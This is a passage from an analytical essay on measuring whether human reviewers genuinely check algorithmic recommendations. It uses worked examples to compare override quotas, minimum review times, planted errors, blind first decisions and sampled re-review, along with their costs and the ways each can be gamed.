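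The word "solely" raises the same difficulty in Arizona as in Article 22. If a medical director opens the file, glances at one page and accepts the recommendation, it is not obvious that she relied on the recommendation alone. But if nothing on that page could have changed her mind, she has added no judgement. Proving this would require evidence of what she does when the recommendation is wrong.

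### When the measure becomes a target

If a regulator set a simple rule that reviewers must override at least 5% of recommendations, some reviewers would have to reject correct ones. In a benefits office where the software makes 1,000 recommendations a month and gets 20 of them wrong, reviewers would have to override at least 50, including at least 30 that were correct.

| Clerk | Overrides | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overturned | Meets the quota |
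|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, ignores the quota | 20 | 20 | 0 | No |
| Careful, meets the quota | 50 | 20 | 30 | Yes |
| Reads nothing, overrides at random | 50 | About 1 | About 49 | Yes |

The quota punishes the only clerk who made no mistakes. It also gives managers a reason to keep bad software, because worse recommendations make it easier to reach 5% honestly. Under a cap on overrides, by contrast, a clerk who has used up her allowance must let later errors through.

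A minimum review time is just as easy to get around. If every case has to stay open for a minute, a clerk can open ten at once, wait a minute and approve them all. The log will show 60 seconds for each, although she had only six seconds per case on average. An auditor could catch her by adding up the times, since 1,000 one-minute reviews in a day would take almost 17 hours, longer than any clerk works. But this check would miss a clerk who opened one case at a time and didn't read it.

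Monitoring can distort behaviour even without a target. The Dutch authority warns that it may make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly, and cites Poland's job centres, where a trainer who had helped design the profiling tool told staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". If clerks think that every override will be investigated and no approval will be, recording overrides makes them rarer. An office could reduce this effect by checking a random sample of approvals just as closely.

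### What better evidence costs

The three main alternatives to a quota need more work, and each has its own weaknesses.

| Method | Main cost | Easy ways to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Override quota | Almost none, because the log already exists | Refuse cases at random |
| Planted errors | Creating believable false cases and stopping them from taking effect | Plant only obvious errors, or warn the staff |
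| Recording the reviewer's view first | A full decision without help in every case tested | Enter any answer, then switch to the software's |
| Sampled re-review | A second full review by a qualified person | Let the second reviewer see and copy the first answer |

Recording reviewers' decisions before they see the recommendation is the most direct way to detect deference. Suppose a clerk decides 200 claims this way and can only pay or refuse each one. She agrees with the software in 150 cases and disagrees in 50. After seeing the recommendations, she switches in 40 of those 50, so her final approval rate for the recommendations is 95%. An independent review then finds that the software was right in 35 of the disagreements and the clerk in 15. If she switched in 30 of the 35 and 10 of the 15, seeing the recommendations led her to correct 30 mistakes and abandon 10 right answers.

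The clerk's manager now knows that when she was right and the software disagreed, she gave up her answer two-thirds of the time. But the method roughly doubles the work if the clerk normally spends most of her time checking the software's reasons, so an office would probably use it only on a sample. A clerk who wanted to cheat could enter "pay" every time without reading. Her first answers would then be suspiciously uniform and much less accurate than her final ones, so the manager would have a good chance of noticing.

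Sampled re-review has the advantage of finding errors that nobody thought to plant. Its difficulty is that errors may be rare. Suppose an office handles 10,000 recommendations a year, and clerks approve 9,700 and override 300. Auditors re-examine 400 approvals and find 8 wrong, which suggests about 194 wrong approvals in the whole year. They also re-examine 100 overrides and find that 60 were corrective, which suggests about 180 in the year. The clerks' estimated catch rate is then

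180 / (180 + 194) = 48%

At ten minutes a file, the 500 reviews take about 83 hours. The estimated catch rate is still rough, because the true number of wrong approvals could plausibly be anywhere from about 84 to 378. That range puts the catch rate between about 32% and 68%, before allowing for uncertainty about the overrides.

Planted errors give similar precision with far fewer cases, because the auditor already knows that each one is wrong. If clerks caught 24 of 50, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably lie between 34% and 62%. Even at an hour each, preparing the 50 false cases would take less time than re-review. But managers whose bonuses depend on the results might choose errors that their staff are sure to notice, so someone outside the office should choose the errors and decide when they appear.

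An auditor re-reviewing a case should not see the clerk's decision or the software's recommendation, because she may defer to them. She should also come from outside the team, since most people dislike reporting a colleague's mistakes. Both precautions cost money, but without them the office could pay for a second review that is no better evidence of human judgment than the first.

None of these tests would have fully answered the question in the Amsterdam case. If Uber had shown that its risk team caught 90% of planted errors, the judges would have had good reason to trust the team in general, but the three drivers could still have asked whether anyone had looked at their own accounts. To answer them, Uber would have needed records made at the time, showing which facts its employees had checked and why those facts supported the accusation.
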